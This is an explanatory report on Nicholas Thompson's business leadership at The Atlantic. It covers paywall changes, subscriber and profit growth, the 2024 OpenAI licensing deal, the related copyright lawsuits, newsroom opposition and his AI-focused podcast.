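Thompson brought the interested parties together and told them which option looked best on the numbers, and they settled on a paywall that was "much tighter" but still allowed some free reading. Axios' *News companies reverse course on hard subscriptions* (2024) describes the 2023 change as a move from a blanket paywall to a more dynamic one. Both descriptions can be right, since a company can vary its rules by visitor and still give away fewer articles overall.

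Thompson named three drawbacks of a hard paywall that a subscription test does not measure: less advertising, possible harm to the brand and possible harm to democracy. In the invented example, blocking the search group to gain one subscriber turns away the other 9,999 visits. In April 2024 The Atlantic published an argument by Richard Stengel, a former managing editor of Time, that publications should make their coverage of that year's election free. Thompson told Tobitt in reply that he would not trade away the magazine's future to open everything up. Stengel's proposal was narrower, covering election reporting and other information useful to voters, but even that could have been expensive because political stories sell many of The Atlantic's subscriptions. Thompson added that the magazine makes stories free when they are "highly in the public interest" and gives free access to students.

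Letting in readers who come from search also matters less as their number falls. Megha Garibaldi, the chief growth officer, said in Flashes & Flames' *Where The Atlantic goes for subs growth* (2025) that the company could no longer count on tens of millions of people finding it by chance.

### Subscribers and profit

In 2020, before Thompson became chief executive, The Atlantic set a target of 1 million subscribers by the end of 2022. Thompson was not keen on it. He preferred to aim for $50 million in subscription revenue, whether from 500,000 people paying $100 or a million paying $50. A company can always reach a subscriber target by selling cheap subscriptions. He later decided the target worked because the company had paired it with profitability. He promised every employee a bonus of $10,000 or 10 percent of salary, whichever was larger.

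In 2023, Thompson said the magazine had 925,000 subscribers and hoped to make a profit in 2024 (Axios, *The Atlantic's ad business takes a short-term hit*). On 28 March 2024, the company announced that it had reached its goals of profitability and 1 million subscriptions (Tameez, 2024, *The Atlantic tops 1 million subscriptions*). TheWrap's *The Atlantic Reaches Profitability, Tops 1 Million Subscribers* quotes the memo to staff. The most recent subscription total is 1.6 million (Kafka, *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*).

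| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | More than 700,000 | Axios |
| June 2021 | About 750,000 | NBC News |
| January 2022 | About 750,000 | Turvill |
| August 2023 | 925,000 | Axios |
| March 2024 | More than 1 million | TheWrap |
| January 2026 | 1.46 million | Masters of Scale |
| September 2026 | 1.6 million | Kafka |

Thompson remembers starting with perhaps 800,000 subscribers, which is a little high and so slightly understates the growth under him. The 2023 count includes newsstand sales and Apple News subscriptions, so not everyone counted subscribed directly through The Atlantic.

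Accounts of when the company became profitable also differ. In 2026 Thompson recalled that people could see the numbers were good by the winter of 2024 and that the company met both goals "by the end of the year". The March announcement is more reliable than this recollection. Tobitt wrote in 2026 that The Atlantic had been profitable since 2023, but in August 2023 Thompson was still talking about reducing the annual loss, which had been about $10 million in 2022.

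The growth in subscribers explains only part of the recovery. In 2020 the company took in just under $75 million, less than $25 million of it from subscriptions. By the spring of 2024 revenue was almost $100 million, about two-thirds of it from subscriptions. Subscription revenue was more than two and a half times its 2020 level, while the number of subscribers had risen by about a third, so the average subscriber was paying roughly twice as much. This was partly because prices rose and partly because many people who had joined on introductory discounts moved to the full rate.

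Revenue from advertising and events, by contrast, fell from about $50 million to about $33 million. Thompson told Axios that his sales staff were concentrating on deals with better margins. In his 2021 slides, he had assumed the company would need about $110 million in revenue to be profitable. It became profitable on less than $100 million, so controlling costs must have mattered too.

### Other causes of the growth

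The Atlantic put up its paywall in September 2019 and had already gained more than 400,000 subscribers by the time it hired Thompson. Goldberg attributes the later growth to readers' willingness to pay for good journalism, and Thompson largely agrees. Thompson told Molloy that his team's methods would work at very few publications, because they depend on long investigative stories that stand out.

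Good journalism doesn't explain when subscriptions grew, though. The Atlantic won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021, 2022 and 2023, but subscriptions barely grew in the first two of those years. The strongest evidence that the business changes helped is from 2023. Subscriptions rose 14 percent that year, with no presidential election, while the company was raising its digital price by a third and changing its paywall.

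Powell Jobs covered years of losses, which gave Thompson time to make The Atlantic profitable. His tests took about two years to show results. People familiar with her thinking told NBC News that she would not cover losses forever, and Thompson says she dislikes being treated "like she's an ATM". He doesn't try to maximise profit. If the company is going to make $2 million, he would put $1.9 million back into it, though he says not everyone there agrees. He won't say how much it makes. AP reported that The Atlantic added nearly 50 journalists in 2025, financed in part by circulation growth. Goldberg hired several from The Washington Post, which was losing money and staff.

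Political news probably contributed more than the paywall to subscriber growth in 2025. The rise from just over 1 million subscribers to 1.46 million implies growth of at least a quarter that year, much faster than in 2023 or 2024. Tobitt reports that The Atlantic gained more new subscribers in the first three months of 2025 than in all of 2024, and connects this with the Signal story. That story appeared on 24 March, a week before the quarter ended, so either that week brought an exceptional number of new subscribers or subscriptions were already selling well after Trump's return to office.

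Early tests showed that people reading the Signal story were willing to subscribe immediately, so The Atlantic changed its offers to steer them away from trials. Thompson suggested that getting every such decision right might turn a 160 percent boost into a 170 percent one. His figures were only illustrative, but they imply that nearly all of the gain came from the story.

Such stories are harder to sell advertising around because, as Thompson put it, nobody wants to buy a fancy watch while reading about bombing Yemen. He also suspects that publications that rely on anti-Trump coverage do worse in the long run, although he has never done the analysis. The Atlantic's monthly sign-ups fell by two-thirds after the surge of 2020. Its subscriber total was still rising in September 2026, a year and a half after the Signal story.

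## Dealing with AI companies and speaking about AI

AI companies scraped The Atlantic's articles, copying the web pages automatically, before Thompson had any say. They used the text to train chatbots that can answer questions people might otherwise take to a magazine. Thompson told Masters of Scale in January 2026 that the scraping clearly broke The Atlantic's terms of service and probably broke copyright law. He also admitted that The Atlantic had not been savvy enough to stop it at the beginning.

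A publisher can sue AI companies, sell them a licence, block their scrapers or wait. Suing may bring the most money, but it takes years, and the court may decide that the copying was legal. A licence pays sooner, but the publisher has to agree a price before anyone knows what the law requires. Blocking protects only what the companies haven't already taken. The Atlantic first used a robots.txt file, which is a request for scrapers to stay away, and Thompson says the AI companies ignored it. The internet company Cloudflare now blocks them for the magazine, and he wishes publishers had started blocking sooner. Waiting is risky because articles may lose their value. Thompson said in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024) that some developers had told him they would soon train on synthetic data, which is text produced by other models, and wouldn't need publishers.

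### The OpenAI deal

The Atlantic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced their agreement on 29 May 2024. The official announcement, OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), described it as a way for more people to find the magazine's journalism and did not mention training. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that OpenAI could train its models on the archive, and Thompson confirmed this to The Verge in July. He described four parts:

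- **Training:** OpenAI may train models on Atlantic articles for two years.
- **Search:** ChatGPT and OpenAI's planned search product may draw on the magazine's articles, with a credit and a link.
- **Technology:** The Atlantic gets credits to build its own tools with OpenAI's models. The first was a browser extension that suggests related Atlantic stories while people read other sites.
- **Contact:** The Atlantic can report problems, such as bad links, directly to OpenAI.

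Neither company disclosed the price. Thompson said the money was material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025, but that nobody should count on it for 2026. He had tried to estimate how much value good journalism had created for OpenAI and what share publishers deserved, but his answer varied greatly depending on how he weighted each factor.

OpenAI also agreed to destroy its copy of the articles. Thompson called this important because The Atlantic would otherwise have little left to sell when the contract ended. But OpenAI can keep using any model it trained on them during the two years, so the magazine's bargaining power depends on OpenAI wanting its articles for its next model. Unless the companies renewed it, the training licence ran out in about May 2026.

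Thompson supported signing the deal because he thought AI was coming whatever The Atlantic did, and was more likely to be good for journalism if publishers took part. He wanted payment, a new source of readers and some influence over how AI search treated news. He had watched publishers rely on Facebook, and thought their worst mistake was changing their stories to suit it. He said The Atlantic's editors would publish exactly what they would have published without the deal.

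He also had reason to think the magazine could survive losing much of its search traffic. After ChatGPT appeared, his staff looked at the 100 most common Google searches that led to The Atlantic, along with a random sample of rarer ones, and asked which of them a perfect chatbot would make unnecessary. People who searched for the magazine by name would still come, but those who asked about the meaning of life would no longer end up at an article by Arthur Brooks. The staff concluded that traffic would fall much more steeply than subscriptions.

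### The New York Times's lawsuit and the price of articles

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, seeking billions of dollars in damages, according to Axios. Thompson also considered suing OpenAI. He told The Verge that he would have negotiated very differently if he had thought The Times had either a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of winning.

As an invented example, suppose a licence is worth $4 million today, and would be worth $10 million if The Times won and nothing if it lost. A publisher that could sell only once should wait if it thought The Times had more than a 40 percent chance of winning, because 0.4 × $10 million is $4 million. A two-year contract makes signing more attractive, since the publisher can take the $4 million now and still ask for the higher price later if The Times wins.

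Thompson also argued that his deal would help The Times. Willison (2024), in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, explained the legal reasoning behind this claim. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the four factors courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original work. If OpenAI pays The Atlantic for training material, The Times can argue that such material has a market price and OpenAI took it without paying.

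The argument is reasonable but partly circular. A copier owes a publisher a fee only if it needed permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Besides permission to train, OpenAI got current articles, advice on its products and a smaller risk of another lawsuit, and a judge could decide that it was paying for those. Thompson said that the case would depend on "1000 things that are more important".

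The New York Times's case against OpenAI was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The publishers in the case say OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has taken OpenAI's side on fair use. The Atlantic did not join the case, but Thompson expects every publisher to get more money if The Times wins and much less if it loses, so the value of The Atlantic's next licence depends heavily on the outcome.

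### Opposition inside The Atlantic

The magazine's journalists, who do not report to Thompson, criticised the deal on the day he announced it. In *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, the technology editor Damon Beres compared it with publishers' earlier deals with social media companies. In 2016 Facebook was paying BuzzFeed to use its livestreaming service, but it later lost interest in such partnerships. By the time Beres wrote, BuzzFeed was worth about 6 percent of its 2016 valuation.

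Thompson told Beres that those publishers had bet their businesses on Facebook, whereas The Atlantic would make no editorial changes. His answer addresses the risk of distorting the journalism, but not Beres's larger worry that AI products could replace visits to publishers' websites or attribute invented ideas to their writers.

Anna Bross, the magazine's head of communications, told Beres that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and that what it displayed could not exceed its "fair-use rights". The second limit is unsettled because OpenAI and publishers are in court over how far those rights go.

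Days before the deal became public, Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, had written in The Atlantic that publishers were making a "huge mistake" by "absolving AI companies of theft", according to GZERO Media.

The Atlantic's union responded on 30 May in NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024). Members said they had learned about the agreement largely from outside sources and that managers would not answer questions about its terms. They asked for the terms and a meeting of the whole staff. Thompson held a staff meeting, which he later described as "quite aggressive" on his part. He told Masters of Scale that the deal had brought him more anger from colleagues than anything else, but that he never doubted it.

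On 1 August, nearly 60 journalists signed a letter to Thompson and Goldberg, which the union presented during contract negotiations. They accepted that AI might have a place at the magazine but wanted a say in how it affected their work, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024). The union was still asking for details of the deal and complained that Thompson discussed it freely with reporters.

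The journalists also had evidence that the partnership was not working as promised. Links were one of the main things OpenAI had offered, but Harrison Dupré, in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*, quotes the journalists' complaint that ChatGPT invented links to partner publications, including The Atlantic, and sent readers to other sites' summaries of its reporting. They were also troubled that OpenAI had demanded Times reporters' notes in the lawsuit.

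Thompson had some sympathy with the anger. He told The Verge that he felt a "violation" when he learned that Meta had trained its Llama model on a pirated copy of his book *The Hawk and the Dove*. But he thought his job was to put that feeling aside and get the best result for the company.

### What the deal delivered, and the Cohere lawsuit

Thompson still defended the arrangement in October 2025. He told Molloy that most AI companies had taken The Atlantic's work and given nothing back, while OpenAI had taken it, paid for it and let the magazine advise on its search product.

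By January 2026 he was telling Masters of Scale that such deals were not enough, because one-time fees did not replace the old arrangement in which Google copied a publisher's pages and sent readers in return. He wanted an AI company to send likely subscribers to The Atlantic, or to let existing subscribers connect their accounts to a chatbot so that its answers could draw on the magazine. None had done either. He gave no figure in either interview for how many readers ChatGPT had sent, although traffic had been one of his main reasons for signing.

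Thompson was disappointed but did not regret the deal. The newsletter article *The Atlantic’s “Deal with the Devil” Carries a Warning for Every Leader* reports that he would now make more such deals, and earlier. He also argued, while discussing the results with Kafka in September 2026, that publishers may need to earn money from a web where bots and AI agents do more of the reading.

In the January interview, Thompson said The Atlantic was "a party to another lawsuit" but didn't name it. He probably meant the case against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that The Atlantic is one of 14 publishers that sued Cohere in February 2025. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the publishers had "adequately alleged" that Cohere's answers closely resembled their articles.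 The ruling didn't decide whether Cohere had broken the law. A magistrate judge later ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in their newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

The Atlantic has licensed its work to one AI company, sued another and blocked scrapers. Thompson sees lawsuits and blocking as ways to pressure companies that won't pay. He also hopes that one of them will decide a reputation for treating publishers fairly is good for business.

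### ProRata and Speakeasy

Thompson thinks ProRata, a company with an AI search engine, has a better model than one-time fees. It estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and shares the revenue accordingly. In his example, The Atlantic contributes 6 percent of an answer and The Guardian 4 percent, so The Atlantic receives 3 percent of the revenue and The Guardian 2 percent. These figures imply that ProRata keeps half the revenue.

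This method would pay publishers for as long as people used their work, but the payments could be small. If each answer earned one cent (an invented figure), ten million answers like the one in his example would earn $100,000. The Atlantic's 3 percent would be $3,000, about as much as 38 subscriptions at $80 a year. The method also requires measuring how much of an answer came from a particular article, which is difficult when a model has learned the same facts from many sources.

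Thompson's website lists him as a member of ProRata's board, which he didn't mention when he called the company's approach "a really good model" in the January interview.

While running The Atlantic, he also tried to build a technology company, Speakeasy.ai, which he founded with Raffi Krikorian. It was a social media platform that used AI and was meant to encourage more positive conversations. They developed it through Emerson Collective, Powell Jobs's company, and later sold the technology to Amplica Labs, part of the businessman Frank McCourt's Project Liberty. Thompson called the sale a good outcome, but joked to The Verge that Speakeasy had not replaced Twitter.

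### His public views on AI

Thompson uses AI enthusiastically but worries about what it will do to his business. In the October 2025 interview, he called AI the best reporting, editorial and fact-checking tool that journalists had ever had, then called it "a force that could completely obliterate us". By "us" he meant publishers, not humanity. He was warning that AI could copy what they do and destroy their business model and their relationship with readers.

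Thompson refuses to let AI write for him. He said that using it to write sentences for *The Running Ground* would have been "unethical and wrong", and that it was a "crappy writer" anyway. He did use it to check passages and to ask whether he had missed a better quotation, but he relied on his human editor when deciding how many runners to profile.

His larger concern in 2024 was that AI would fill the web with material that readers could not distinguish from real reporting. He told The Verge that finding legitimate work among billions of imitations was one of the most serious problems. He thinks The Atlantic is as well placed as any publication to deal with this because it runs long, reported stories by writers whom readers know and trust.

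Thompson has said little in these interviews about wider questions of AI safety, such as whether developers can control very capable systems or whether those systems could cause a catastrophe. His comments on regulation are mostly about publishers. In January 2026 he said that new laws could force AI companies to pay for journalism. He thought Europe or Australia might pass them but the United States would not. When The Verge's Nilay Patel asked him about the failure to regulate social media, he talked about how AI search should display text and links. His 2018 essay on the AI cold war dealt with a broader danger, but one that came from rivalry between governments. He may have said more in his daily videos.

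Thompson asks other people about AI safety. On 29 April 2026 he released an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recorded at the company's offices. According to The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026), they discussed AI's dangers, its effect on young people, and whether people's understanding of AI is keeping up with its power. Altman also talked about OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said AI had not reached that point.

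In June, Thompson interviewed Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. Bengio argued for "Scientist AI", a system designed to be accurate and honest rather than to please its users, and for more international cooperation. Thompson's choice of guests and questions shows that he takes the subject seriously, but not how worried he is about it.

### The videos, the podcast and the newsroom

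Thompson has long posted a short daily video on LinkedIn, first about "the most interesting thing in tech" and now about the most interesting thing in AI. He stopped for about two weeks when he joined The Atlantic. When he resumed, a commenter asked why he was still making the videos now that he was CEO of The Atlantic.

Thompson told Masters of Scale that making his videos forces him to keep learning, and that he later found they helped the business. Many chief marketing officers watch them, and he wants those executives to buy advertising in The Atlantic. He doesn't let the communications staff approve what he says because he thinks rehearsed videos would be worthless. He says he makes the videos as a journalist and sometimes upsets The Atlantic's advertisers and partners. He has about two million followers across social media.

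The videos led to a podcast, Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, in which he interviews researchers and executives at length. Re:think is outside the newsroom and makes material that advertisers pay for, and the podcast's page is in the sponsored section of The Atlantic's website. Thompson is doing something close to his old job, but on the business side of a company whose journalists also cover AI.

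This caused trouble in October 2026, when Tani reported on it for Semafor. *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era* (Owens, 2026) quotes the main passage of the report. Staff complained that Thompson's interviews with prominent guests such as Altman were, intentionally or not, undercutting the newsroom's own efforts. Four people familiar with the situation told Semafor that the podcast was a particular source of friction between Thompson and Goldberg.

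Owens found the podcast "pretty harmless". He pointed out that Thompson has no influence over the newsroom and tells listeners at the start of each episode that the newsroom was not involved. He also thought Thompson had earned some leeway by helping to make The Atlantic successful, and that companies should get used to employees building their own audiences.

The staff's complaint was about competition, and that defence would better answer a complaint about interference. An executive with time for only one interview with The Atlantic might prefer to speak to its chief executive than to a reporter investigating the executive's company. The passage Owens quotes does not identify an interview that the newsroom lost this way, so the harm done by the podcast is hard to judge. Owens adds that the sponsorship money goes back into The Atlantic. This makes it less likely that Thompson is doing the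 podcast for personal profit, but it also gives the business side a reason to keep pursuing guests whom the journalists want.
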